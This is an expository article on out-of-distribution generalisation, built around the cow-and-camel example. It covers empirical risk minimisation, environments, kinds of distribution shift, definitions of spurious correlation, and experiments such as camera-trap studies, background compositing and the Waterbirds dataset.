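# Out-of-distribution generalisation and the cow-and-camel problem: why models that learn correlations fail when the background changes

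## The cow and camel example, and the terms needed to state it

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to predict well on data that were unavailable during training and differ statistically from the training data. Arjovsky (2021), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns to translate English into French from United Nations documents. Translating new United Nations documents is an in-distribution problem because they come from the same process as the old ones. Translating requests from ordinary users, which have more colloquial phrasing and different sentence lengths, is an out-of-distribution problem. Developers of a self-driving car face the same problem when they collect data in a few cities and want the car to drive in many others.

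*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced a now-standard illustration. Imagine a team that collects and labels photographs of cows and camels to train a program to tell them apart. Because of where people tend to take such pictures, most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. The team trains a convolutional neural network, a common type of network for images, but finds that it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. The network had reached a low training error simply by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

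Arjovsky and colleagues call this a thought experiment, but they narrate it like an experiment they ran, so a reader could easily think that somebody trained the network. The network in their story never misclassifies a camel as a cow. Later papers added the camel in the pasture. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, describe a network that associates camels with deserts and fails when they appear against other backgrounds, and Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, put the camel on grassland. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, reverse both backgrounds, so that at test time all the cows are in deserts and all the camels are in meadows.

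### Three photographs of cows

The 2019 paper cites *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, van Horn and Perona, 2018) for "cows and camels", but the observation in that work is much smaller. Its opening figure shows three photographs of cows, each with the five labels to which Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service, gave the highest confidence. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" at 0.99, along with "pasture" and "grass". For a cow on a beach, it returned "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all at 0.97 or higher, and no word for the animal. The third photograph, also by the sea, received "mammal" at 0.96 but not "cow".

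Beery and colleagues introduce the figure with the word "anecdotally", which seems right. They tested no camels, and the service did not have to choose between two animals, so it never mistook a cow for a camel. It left "cow" out of its top five labels, and the figure would not show a "cow" in sixth place. The three photographs also differ in more than their landscape. Since the figure contains no information about Clarifai's training pictures, a reader cannot tell whether a shortage of cows on beaches caused the omission. The paper's measurements on camera-trap photographs of wild animals in the American Southwest are much stronger evidence than the cow pictures.

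Later citations have blurred the distinction between this thought experiment and an actual experiment. A footnote in *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) describes a model that trains on camels against sand and cows against grass and then "gets confused" by cows on sand. It credits the result to Beery and colleagues, who ran no such test. Nagarajan and colleagues likewise cite them for the "cow-camel classification task". These citations don't make the thought experiment wrong, but it is not evidence by itself, and the evidence has to come from actual experiments.

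*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes an experiment that closely follows the cow-and-camel example, using unedited photographs of similar-looking animals such as the ptarmigan and the prairie-chicken. In training, each species appears against only one kind of background, for example snow for one and grass for the other. The test set contains pictures with the pairings swapped and a fifth of the ordinary pictures, which the experimenters held back from training. A model that identifies the species by the background gets the swapped pictures wrong.

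### The vocabulary of supervised learning

The cow and camel task is a supervised learning task, in which a program learns from examples that come with the right answer. Each example's input, usually written X, is a photograph, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. Its label, written Y, is the right answer, either "cow" or "camel".

A feature is a property of the input that a model can use to make a prediction. The animal's outline, the presence of a hump and the dominant colour of the landscape are all features. In older systems, engineers chose the features by hand. A deep network learns its own from the pixels during training, which is why the team in the story could be surprised by the ones it had learned.

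A classifier is a function f that takes a photograph and returns a label, or a probability for each label. A rule that always answers "cow" is a classifier, and so is one that answers "cow" if the picture is mostly green. Training is a search through a large family of such functions, guided by a collection of pictures called the training set. The developers keep a separate collection, the test set, to measure how well the finished classifier does on pictures that weren't used in training.

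To compare classifiers one needs a score. A loss function ℓ assigns a number to each prediction according to how wrong it is; the simplest gives 0 for a correct label and 1 for an incorrect one. The risk of a classifier is its expected loss,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where the expectation runs over all the pictures that might turn up, each weighted by how likely it is. With the 0-or-1 loss, the risk is just the probability of a wrong answer. The weights come from a probability distribution over pictures and labels together. In the story's training data this distribution gives a high probability to a cow on grass, a high probability to a camel on sand, and low probabilities to the other two combinations.

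Nobody knows that distribution. What the team has is n labelled photographs, so it computes the average loss on those instead:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This average is the empirical risk, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the classifier that makes it as low as possible. Anyone who trains an image classifier without specifying a special method is almost certainly using some version of ERM.

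The usual reason to expect a classifier with a low average loss on n old photographs to do well on new ones is the assumption that the training and test pictures are all independent draws from the same distribution. The field abbreviates this to "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed". Independence means that one photograph has no bearing on which photograph comes next. Identical distribution means, for the cows, that the test pictures show them on grass as often as the training pictures did. Under this assumption, and with enough examples for the flexibility of the classifier, the empirical risk is close to the true risk and ERM is very hard to beat. Arjovsky notes that no method can do better in the long run unless it assumes something more about the data.

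*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) compares the i.i.d. assumption to an exam that covers only the types of problem that came up in class. The theorems that learning theorists began to prove in the 1980s hold only under this assumption. When it fails, a model may still do well, but the theorems don't predict whether it will. The paper points out that they cannot account even for trivial successes, such as a network that still tells cats from dogs after a change in the pictures so slight that no practitioner would expect trouble.

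The assumption rarely holds once a model is in use. In a 2019 paper by Arjovsky and colleagues, a fictional student recalls a professor calling it "the big lie in machine learning". Developers often make it true of their test sets, however, by pooling all the data, shuffling it and splitting it in two. The paper gives the example of MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the people who compiled MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets contained similar blends of writers. If the team in the story does the same, its test set will show cows on grass at the same rate as its training set, and the green-and-beige rule will score about as well on both. The team won't see the flaw until the model is given pictures of cows on a beach.

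### Environments

Shuffling also discards information that might have helped. Suppose the photographs came from two countries, and that green pastures are the background for 80% of the cows in the first country and 90% in the second. These figures are from Arjovsky and colleagues; the thesis adds the United Kingdom and Goa, where cows wander onto beaches, as places that might differ in this way. Anyone who keeps the two collections separate can see that the association between cows and green varies from place to place while the shape of a cow stays the same, but this can't be seen once the collections are mixed.

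An environment is one set of circumstances under which data arise, such as a country, a camera, a hospital or a year. Each environment e has its own distribution and therefore its own risk, Rᵉ(f). When the training data come from several environments, ERM pools them and minimises the average loss over the pool. An environment differs from a group, another common term in this literature, which means a combination of label and background. Nagarajan and colleagues count four groups: cows on grass, camels on sand, and the two rarer pairings. The British and Goan pictures might each contain all four groups, but in different proportions.

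We can calculate the risk of the rule "green means cow, beige means camel" from the 80% and 90% figures. For simplicity, we assume that both countries supply equally many pictures, that half of the pictures from each show cows, and that every camel and every remaining cow stands on sand. The rule is then wrong on 10% of the pictures from the first country and 5% of those from the second. Its error on the pooled pictures is 7.5%, which many teams would accept. On a coast where all the cows are on the beach, the same rule is wrong half the time, and under the complete reversal that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, it is wrong every time. A classifier that relies on the animal's shape, and identifies it perfectly, has a risk of zero in all of these places.

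Classifying by shape has zero risk on the training distribution and classifying by background has a risk of 7.5%, so the background rule does not minimise risk even there. The usual account of the example omits this, but Arjovsky points out in the thesis that with unlimited data from a single environment, ERM would choose the cow's shape, because shape predicts the label perfectly and greenness predicts it only most of the time. If a network still learns the landscape, the definition of ERM cannot be the whole reason. Limited data, or the way networks search for a classifier, must also contribute.

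Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), who include three of the 2019 paper's four authors, turn the story into a problem that a computer can run. Their paper, *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, replaces each photograph with ten numbers, five for the animal and five for the background. They generate 10,000 examples in each of three environments, where the background matches the animal 95%, 97% and 99% of the time and cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the examples, respectively. For the test, they shuffle the background numbers among the examples so that the background no longer gives any information about the animal.

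A pure "green detector", as Aubin and colleagues call it, errs on 5%, 3% and 1% of the training examples. After the shuffle, the same probabilities imply that it would err on about 43%, 50% and 42%. The linear classifier that Aubin and colleagues trained by ERM had test errors of 40%, 47% and 40%, so it had learned little more than a green detector. A classifier trained on data with the backgrounds already shuffled made no errors, which shows that the animal numbers were enough to solve the task. But the result depends on how Aubin and colleagues scaled the data. They made the animal numbers a hundredth of the size of the background numbers, which makes the animal much harder to pick up. Whether real photographs resemble that arrangement is an empirical question.

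The example raises three questions. The first is what the model should be able to classify. The answers differ between versions of the story, and include a few cows on beaches, cows and camels against either background in any proportion, and a world with every pairing reversed. Low risk on the training distribution cannot be the goal, because the green detector nearly achieves it already. The second question is why the model fails, given that the animal's shape was also in the training pictures and would have worked better. The third is how to prevent the failure. The team could photograph more cows on beaches, or keep its environments separate and train in a way that uses the differences between them. But learning which properties go together may never be enough, and a robust classifier may need some knowledge of what causes what.

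## What "out-of-distribution" and "spurious" mean

Since low risk on the training data cannot be the goal, Arjovsky and colleagues propose that the classifier f should have the smallest possible value of

Rᴼᴼᴰ(f) = max Rᵉ(f), taken over every environment e in E_all.

Here Rᵉ(f) is again the classifier's risk in environment e. E_all is the set of environments in which the classifier has to work, and "max" takes the highest risk among them. The training data come from E_tr, a smaller set within E_all. For the cows, E_tr contains the two countries that supplied the photographs, and E_all might also include a coast where all the cows are on the beach. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) set the same goal in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Arjovsky and colleagues include hypothetical conditions in E_all, and mention environments in which someone has switched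 off the Sun.

Two classifiers can rank differently on worst-case error than on average error. Suppose a network classifies animals by shape and is wrong on 25% of pictures, wherever they come from. The table compares it with the background rule, "green means cow, beige means camel", using the error rates calculated earlier.

| Classifier | First country | Second country | Coast | Average | Worst case |
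|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 10% | 5% | 50% | 21.7% | 50% |
| Mediocre shape classifier | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The background rule does better on average but worse than the shape classifier in the worst case. The average depends on how many pictures each place supplies. If the two countries contribute equally, the background rule stays ahead until the coast supplies about 41% of the pictures. The worst case doesn't depend on these proportions, so it is useful when nobody knows where people will use the classifier. But a single very unusual environment can decide a ranking based on the worst case.

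*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) proposes a compromise: assume a probability distribution over environments, and look for a classifier whose risk stays below some level with a chosen probability. If 19 regions in 20 resemble the first country and the last is the coast, the background rule has a risk of at most 10% with probability 0.95, and it beats the shape classifier when 0.95 is the chosen probability. At 0.99, the coast can no longer be ignored, and the shape classifier does better.

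Taking the maximum over the training environments alone would not be enough, because the background rule's worst result in the two countries is 10%, still well below 25%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under some technical conditions, minimising the largest training risk amounts to minimising a weighted average of the training risks, which is ordinary training with the environments reweighted. The OOD goal is different because it also covers environments that supply no training data.

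### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces the data met in use. To classify shifts, researchers split the joint distribution of photographs and labels into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y given X).

P(X) describes how often each kind of photograph occurs, and P(Y given X) gives the probability of each label for a given photograph. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y given X) stays the same. If the team moves from the pastures to the coast, it gets many more pictures of beaches, but the correct label for a photograph of a cow is still "cow".

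In a concept shift, P(Y given X) changes. Suppose labellers first use "cow" for all cattle and later reserve it for adult females. The correct label for the same photograph of a bull then changes.

Label shift is easier to describe with the opposite split, P(Y) · P(X given Y). The proportions of the labels change, but the pictures within each label look as they did before. This would happen if the team began collecting photographs near a camel market and the share of camels rose from half to nine tenths. A clear photograph would be no harder to classify, but "camel" would now be the better guess for a blurred one.

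The terms vary between papers. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a test for models that take both images and text, contrasts covariate shift with "semantic shift", where the test labels never occurred in training. Pictures of llamas would be an example for a model trained only on cows and camels.

The kind of shift can also depend on which features a model uses. The move to the coast is a covariate shift for a model that uses the whole photograph, but a concept shift for one that uses only the background colour. With the figures above, and with camels always on sand, one in six beige pictures shows a cow in the first country and one in eleven does in the second. On the coast, where every picture is beige, half of them show a cow. The relationship the background model learned between colour and animal no longer holds, although what makes an animal a cow has not changed.

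### Related problems

Three other research problems also concern unfamiliar data. One is domain adaptation, in which developers have unlabelled samples from the place where they will use the model. *Supervision Adaptation Balancing In-distribution Generalization and Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses access to these samples to distinguish domain adaptation from OOD generalisation. If the team could collect unlabelled beach photographs before finishing its classifier, it would learn that sand was going to be common. In OOD generalisation, the team has only the pictures from the two countries.

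OOD detection is the task of recognising that an input is unfamiliar. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and groups the task with anomaly detection, novelty detection and similar problems. A cow-and-camel classifier with a good detector would decline to label a llama. It might also decline to label a cow on a beach, and a person could then look at the picture. That would avoid a mistake, but OOD generalisation requires the answer "cow". Lin and colleagues describe a recent move towards detectors that flag any input the classifier would get wrong, including familiar animals in unusual places.

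Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that somebody has altered on purpose to cause an error, often by changing pixels so slightly that people don't notice. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) treats such inputs and ordinary OOD data as distinct forms of distribution shift, which researchers have traditionally studied separately. Ordinary OOD data, such as a photo of a cow on a beach, isn't made to fool a classifier. The "max" in the OOD risk resembles an opponent's choice, but this opponent can choose only the environment, and the pictures within it are still drawn at random. An adversary in the usual sense can tailor each picture to the weaknesses of a particular classifier.

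### Why no method can handle every shift

Whatever training method is used on data from the two countries, there is a possible environment in which the resulting classifier is wrong every time. That environment contains only photographs that never occur in either country, each with the opposite label to the one the classifier gives it. A different method might have done well there, but it would fail in another environment constructed the same way. The training data are identical in all these cases, so they offer no reason to prepare for one of the environments over another.

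Assuming covariate shift doesn't help, because keeping P(Y given X) fixed only constrains photographs that occur in both the training and the new domain. The training data contain no information about the labels of the rest. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) uses this gap to prove an impossibility result. If a representation of the data works well in one new domain, one can construct another permissible domain in which it works badly.

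Access to unlabelled pictures from the coast would not remove the difficulty either. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reviews theorems about this situation. One assumes that the labels depend on the inputs in the same way in both places, and that a single classifier does well in both, as a good shape classifier would. Even then, a learning method can have a more than 50% chance of ending up with an error above 50%. Theorems that rule this out also assume that the inputs in the two places have similar distributions.

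These constructed environments are absurd because cows don't turn into camels when they reach the sea, but that is knowledge about animals, which somebody has to add to the problem. Ye and colleagues give an example that common sense doesn't settle. In every training environment, images of the digit 0 have a red background and images of the digit 1 have a blue one, and in every other environment the colours are swapped. The training data doesn't determine whether the task is to classify digits or colours.

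Ye and colleagues also state an assumption that would link the training environments to the rest. They define the variation of a feature as the largest difference between any two environments in how the feature is distributed among pictures with the same label. A feature is informative if its distribution differs clearly between labels in every environment. They call the problem learnable if there is a function s such that any sufficiently informative feature with variation v across the training environments has variation at most s(v) across all environments. The function must satisfy s(0) = 0 and approach 0 as v does. A sufficiently informative feature that barely varies across the training environments must therefore barely vary across all environments.

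In training, 80% of the cow pictures are green in one country and 90% in the other, and no camel pictures are green in either, so greenness has a variation of 0.1. Adding the coast, where no cow stands on grass, raises the variation to 0.9. A function with s(0.1) = 0.9 allows for this, though it gives a very weak guarantee. If 90% of the cows had been on grass in both countries, the training variation would have been 0. Since s(0) must be 0, no permissible function would then cover the coast, and the problem would be unlearnable. The small difference between the countries matters because it is the only sign in the data that greenness can vary. But nobody can check s before using the classifier, because it describes environments we have no data from.

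The choice of E_all is thus part of the problem statement, and it can determine the answer by itself. In a numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the environments are interventions that can set one unstable variable to any value, such as a million, so any rule that gives that variable weight has unlimited risk. They also cap the random noise in the quantity to be predicted; without that cap, every rule would have unlimited risk. Most authors are less explicit. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) complain that researchers rarely specify the distributions to which they want a model to generalise. They point out that a "natural" shift could mean pictures from another city or from another continent, and that a correlation might hold under one shift but not the other.

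### Three meanings of "spurious"

Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious if we don't expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. In their sense, a spurious correlation is one that isn't stable across environments. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, starts with an older meaning from statistics, in which two variables appear to be related, but only by coincidence or because an outside variable influences both. Many machine-learning papers use neither meaning and call a feature spurious because people would consider it irrelevant to the task.

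Bell and Wang examined how 287 papers justify the word "spurious". Of these papers, 44% cited failure on new data, 36% irrelevance, 28% social or ethical harm, and 18% a difference from what a human would use. Some gave more than one reason. Only 12 papers, or 4%, used the causal meaning that is standard in statistics.

A correlation can be spurious in one of these senses but not in another. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, so a statistician would call the correlation spurious. But the correlation is stable, and a model that used the brightness of the night to predict the tides might do reasonably well. To illustrate human relevance, they use a photograph of an angler holding a tench from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. ImageNet has a label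 for "tench" but none for "angler", so only the fish is relevant by its standards, though other people might consider the angler relevant too.

Whether habitat is a spurious feature depends on which meaning of "spurious" is used. Where an animal stands is real evidence about its species, which is why field guides list habitat alongside size and colour. A naturalist who sees a distant brown shape in a desert should consider a camel more likely than a cow.

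The correlation between cows and pastures is mostly not spurious in the causal sense. Moving a camel to a meadow doesn't turn it into a cow, but an animal's species does affect where it lives. Farmers keep cows on grass because cows eat grass, so part of the correlation is causal. Another part may come from where people like to take photographs, which Arjovsky and colleagues describe as a selection bias. Only this second part resembles what statisticians call a spurious correlation.

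People disagree about which features are spurious. A naturalist uses habitat to identify an animal, while a person hired to label photographs would try to ignore it. Bell and Wang point out that Waterbirds, a widely used test in which a model sorts water birds from land birds, is built on the assumption that the background is irrelevant. That assumption is odd because the two classes are named after where the birds live.

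Under the instability meaning, whether habitat is spurious depends on E_all. If E_all covers wild animals in their home ranges, habitat may be stable enough to count as a core feature. If it also includes zoos, farms and the beaches of Goa, habitat is spurious. This dependence is useful because people who disagree about habitat can compare their lists of environments and, with data from those environments, measure whether the correlation holds. There is no similar procedure for deciding what is relevant.

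An unstable feature can still be useful. If a photograph is so blurred that the animal's shape gives no clue, a guess from the background is wrong 10% of the time in the first country, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On the coast, guessing from the background is no worse than a coin toss. It does harm only where most of the pairings are reversed, so the case for ignoring the background depends on whether E_all contains such places.

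### Distance from a web-scale training set

The team in the story could check that its training set had almost no cows on beaches. A training set of billions of web images certainly includes some. For a model trained on those images, a test set of beach cows is out of distribution only in the sense that such pictures make up a larger share of the test set than of the training data.

*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) measures this kind of difference by dividing the frequency of each kind of input in the test by its frequency in training, then taking the largest ratio. The paper is about language models that learn a task from examples in their prompt, but the reasoning also applies to pictures. The test error can't exceed the error on the training distribution multiplied by this ratio. Suppose beach cows make up one in 1,000 training pictures and half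 of the test pictures. The ratio is then at least 500, so a model with an error of 0.1% on the training distribution could be wrong on half of the test if all its mistakes were about beach cows. If the training data contained no beach cows, the ratio would be infinite and the bound would not limit the test error, as the impossibility argument suggests.

A single ratio assumes a fixed test distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that people adapt their prompts to a deployed language model's outputs, so the distribution changes in response to the model. More fundamentally, nobody can count "kinds of input" without first deciding which differences matter, and recent attempts to measure distance differ in which ones they count.

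ImageNet-C, an older test, added blur, noise and similar damage to photographs. Models trained on the clean ImageNet pictures had rarely met such damage, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similar images in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned pictures from the web. The old test therefore no longer shows how models trained on such web data handle unfamiliar damage. Li and colleagues devised six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller ones. To show that these are further from the web data, they used a standard distance between the average features of two image collections, which was about 70 for the new test and about 40 for the old one. They also counted the new test's greater difficulty as evidence of distance, which is less convincing because a heavily damaged picture can be hard to recognise even when the damage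 is familiar. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on the new test.

Measuring how close each test picture is to its nearest neighbour in the training data seems more direct. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. On a test made of sketches, CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches without a close match and up to 69% of those with a near-duplicate. When they removed the closest matches from the training data and retrained CLIP, its accuracy fell only slightly, which appeared to show that it could generalise well beyond its training data.

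A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found about 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions still in that reduced training set. When they trained CLIP on 57 million images selected as ordinary photographs, its accuracy on renditions was 17.8%, against 39.6% for a model trained on an equally large random sample from the web. The two models did about equally well on photographs. The sketches were therefore not close to any individual picture in the reduced training set, but their style was still represented there.

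Neither measure addresses the combination of a common animal with a common place. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, come closest to the cow on the beach. For each pair of words in the LAION-400M captions, they compare how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI = log [ P(both words) / (P(first word) · P(second word)) ].

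Suppose, using invented figures, that "cow" appears in one caption in 1,000 and "beach" in one in 100. If the words occurred independently, about 4,000 of the 400 million captions would contain both. If only 400 do, the PMI is log(1/10), or about −2.3. The pairing is then rarer than chance would predict, even though the model has trained on hundreds of examples of it.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each pairing an object with something more or less usual for it, and asked CLIP to name the object. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the most unusual pairs than for the 5% with the most usual. They report a correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy, which must describe averages over many images, because a 14-point gap leaves a lot of variation between individual images. Because these images were synthetic, Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other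 objects into real photographs, and found a gap of 10 points. Captions don't record everything in a photograph, and many people who photograph a cow on a beach will mention only the cow. Even so, these results are good evidence that a pairing can be present in the training data and still be rare enough to cause errors.

Many commercial models have secret training data, so none of these comparisons is possible for them. Lin and colleagues call the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar data "ill-defined" for models that combine vision and language. They define it by how well training has covered the meaning of an object, and count an object as OOD if it is incidental to the scene or has an abnormal form. A cow that fills a beach photograph might therefore be in-distribution, while a distant cow behind some bathers would not be. They find such cases by looking for objects to which several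 image-and-text models give unusually low scores, and then having people check them. Other models also do worse on these cases, but choosing cases that similar models find difficult makes that result likely.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, instead use a language model's internal activity to judge how far an input is out of distribution. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes this activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. An input counts as further out of distribution if the description needs more features, especially rare ones, or fits badly. They first tried this on a small model that they had trained only on simple stories without typing errors, so that they knew what was unfamiliar to it. When they put an error in every word, the number of active features rose by nearly 30% in one of the model's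 layers.

Researchers lose that advantage with large models. Typing errors in 5% of the words of exam questions reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model from Meta, from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano from 91.3% to 86.5%. The errors also activated more features in Llama, whose internal activity the researchers could inspect. But a model trained on text from the web has been trained on many typing errors. The experiment shows that misspelt questions are harder for these models and that Llama processes them differently. It does not show that the questions lie outside the training distribution.

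## Experiments in which the background changes

Camera traps come close to the setting of the cow-and-camel story, because each camera photographs many animals against one landscape. Biologists fix these cameras in place to monitor wildlife, and movement or heat sets them off, so no photographer chooses the view. Beery and colleagues, whose three photographs of cows are the basis of the story, did their main experiments on camera-trap images. They picked 20 camera locations at random in the American Southwest, which gave them 57,868 images. Each image had one of 15 labels, such as "bobcat", "coyote" or "bird", or was marked empty. Because all the cameras stood in one region, the same species and similar plants appeared throughout.

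Each location is an environment. Beery and colleagues kept nine locations for testing and one for deciding when to stop training. From the remaining ten, they put pictures taken on odd-numbered days into a test set and nearly all those taken on even-numbered days into a training set of 13,553 images. They alternated the days because splitting the pictures at a single date also introduced seasonal changes. The test images comprised 15,827 from familiar locations and 23,275 from new ones.

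They then fine-tuned Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, once on whole images and once on images cropped to the animal. The table gives its error rates, excluding the empty images.

| Input | Familiar locations | New locations | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.06% | 41.04% | 21.98 | 115% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.42 | 140% |

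On whole images, the error more than doubled at the new locations. Label shift probably doesn't explain this, since the mix of species was similar in the two test sets. The network may have learned to recognise particular hillsides and bushes.

The results for cropped images suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Cropping removes most of the landscape, so if the landscape were the whole problem, most of the gap should have disappeared. The gap fell by about half in percentage points, but cropping also more than halved the error at familiar locations, where the landscape had not changed. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from the network no longer having to find a small animal in a large picture. Relative to the error at familiar locations, the gap was larger after cropping than before.

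A rectangular crop still contains some background around the animal, which may account for part of the remaining gap. But the cameras also differed between locations. Some used infrared light and others a white flash, and they stood at different angles and distances from the animals. Beery and colleagues show two mistakes on cropped pictures from new locations. The network labelled a bobcat "cat" with an average confidence of 0.82, and a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon" with a confidence of 0.84. Neither mistake seems to come from the landscape. The study measures the combined effect of a new location's background, lighting, camera and viewpoint, and cannot separate them.

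Beery and colleagues also estimated how much more training data a model would need to do as well at new locations as at familiar ones. They plotted the error for each species against its number of training pictures and fitted lines through the points. According to these lines, a model needed about 500 training examples of a species to reach a certain error at familiar locations and about 10,000, or 20 times as many, to reach the same error at new ones. This held for both whole and cropped images.

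The factor of 20 is very rough. On average, the number of examples accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in error between species. The lines also compare common species with rare ones, which isn't the same as collecting more pictures of one species. All the training pictures came from the same ten locations, so we can't tell from the estimate how much a smaller number of pictures from additional locations would have helped.

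### A smaller gap for detectors

The gap was much smaller for detectors, which draw a box around the animal. Beery and colleagues scored them by mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the animals and draws fewer false boxes. They scored about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones. The error, taken as the shortfall from 100%, was roughly 30% higher at new locations, compared with 115% higher for the whole-image classifier. The cameras took bursts of up to five frames, and when the experimenters used only the highest-confidence box from each burst, the detectors scored about 85% at both familiar and new locations.

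The detector results also show that relative measures can make a small change look large. Under the most lenient scoring, which accepted a burst if the best box in any frame was right, one detector's score fell from 94.95% to 92.13%. The drop is less than three points, but the error rate rose by 56% in relative terms because it was so low to begin with. The 140% increase for cropped animals needs the same caution, although that rise, at 11 points, is also large in absolute terms.

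Detectors do not necessarily cope better than classifiers with new environments. In *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of object detection under distribution shift, Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) argue that detection is harder to transfer than classification. A detector has to locate an object as well as name it, and if its first stage misses the object, the later stages cannot recover it. The survey includes shifts from clear weather to fog and from ordinary images to radar, which are more drastic than a move between camera traps in one region.

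### Pasting the same object onto another background

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the background by keeping the object the same and changing only its surroundings. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this with ImageNet in *Noise or Signal*. They grouped some of its images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images.

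Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background, which might cause a network to fail. Xiao and colleagues therefore made two sets of composites. In Mixed-Same, each object has a background from another picture of its own class, so an insect might move from one leaf to another. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a class chosen at random. Both sets have the same flaws from pasting, but the background is still a clue to the right answer only in Mixed-Same. The difference in accuracy between them, which Xiao and colleagues call the "BG-gap", measures how much the networks depend on that clue.

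The control makes a big difference to the result. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on ImageNet, classified 96.2% of the original pictures correctly, 82.3% of those in Mixed-Same and 76.3% of those in Mixed-Rand. Accuracy fell by 20 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, but 14 of those points were also lost on Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the right class. We can attribute the remaining 6 to the background's class.

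The gap ranged from 6 to 14 points for the ImageNet-trained networks and from 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on pictures from the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues tried to explain this difference but could not. Dividing the classes more finely reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and a sixteenfold increase in training data had no noticeable effect.

They also trained networks on pictures with the objects removed. These networks chose the right class 40% to 50% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Some of that success came from the blanked-out area, which unintentionally showed roughly how big the object had been. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on the pictures without objects. Even so, the backgrounds clearly contained a lot of information about the class.

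In the paper's most alarming result, the experimenters could fool a network on 87.5% of the objects by choosing the background to cause an error. For each of these objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because they tried many backgrounds for each object. The most effective insect backgrounds led a network to label up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects, but most backgrounds were far less effective.

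Xiao and colleagues also report that networks needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures correctly. They counted a picture if the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was pasted onto a random background. This probably overstates the share, because the new background or the pasting itself may have caused some of the errors.

The objects alone contained enough information for much better results. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained on the random composites scored 17.3 points higher on Mixed-Rand than a network trained on ordinary pictures. Its accuracy varied by no more than 3.8 points across all five test sets that contained the object. But it did worse than the ordinary network on the original pictures, where the background usually helps.

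### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Xiao and colleagues mostly tested networks trained on pictures with their original ImageNet backgrounds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, also controlled the correlation between object and background in training, which makes their experiment closer to the cow-and-camel story. They built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs, using outlines drawn by annotators, and placing them in pictures of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, "waterbirds" and all other species "landbirds".

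In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land, so there are enough pictures of the combinations that are rare in training for a reliable measurement.

The two labels and two backgrounds define four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group has the lowest:

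worst-group accuracy = min P(f(X) = Y given group g), taken over the four groups g.

This measure is a version of the worst-case goal that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, with E_all containing every mixture of the four groups. In any such mixture, the overall accuracy is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst of them. A classifier with a worst-group accuracy of 90% would be at least 90% accurate even if every waterbird were pictured in a forest, provided the pictures within each group stayed the same. The guarantee doesn't extend to new groups, such as birds in a desert.

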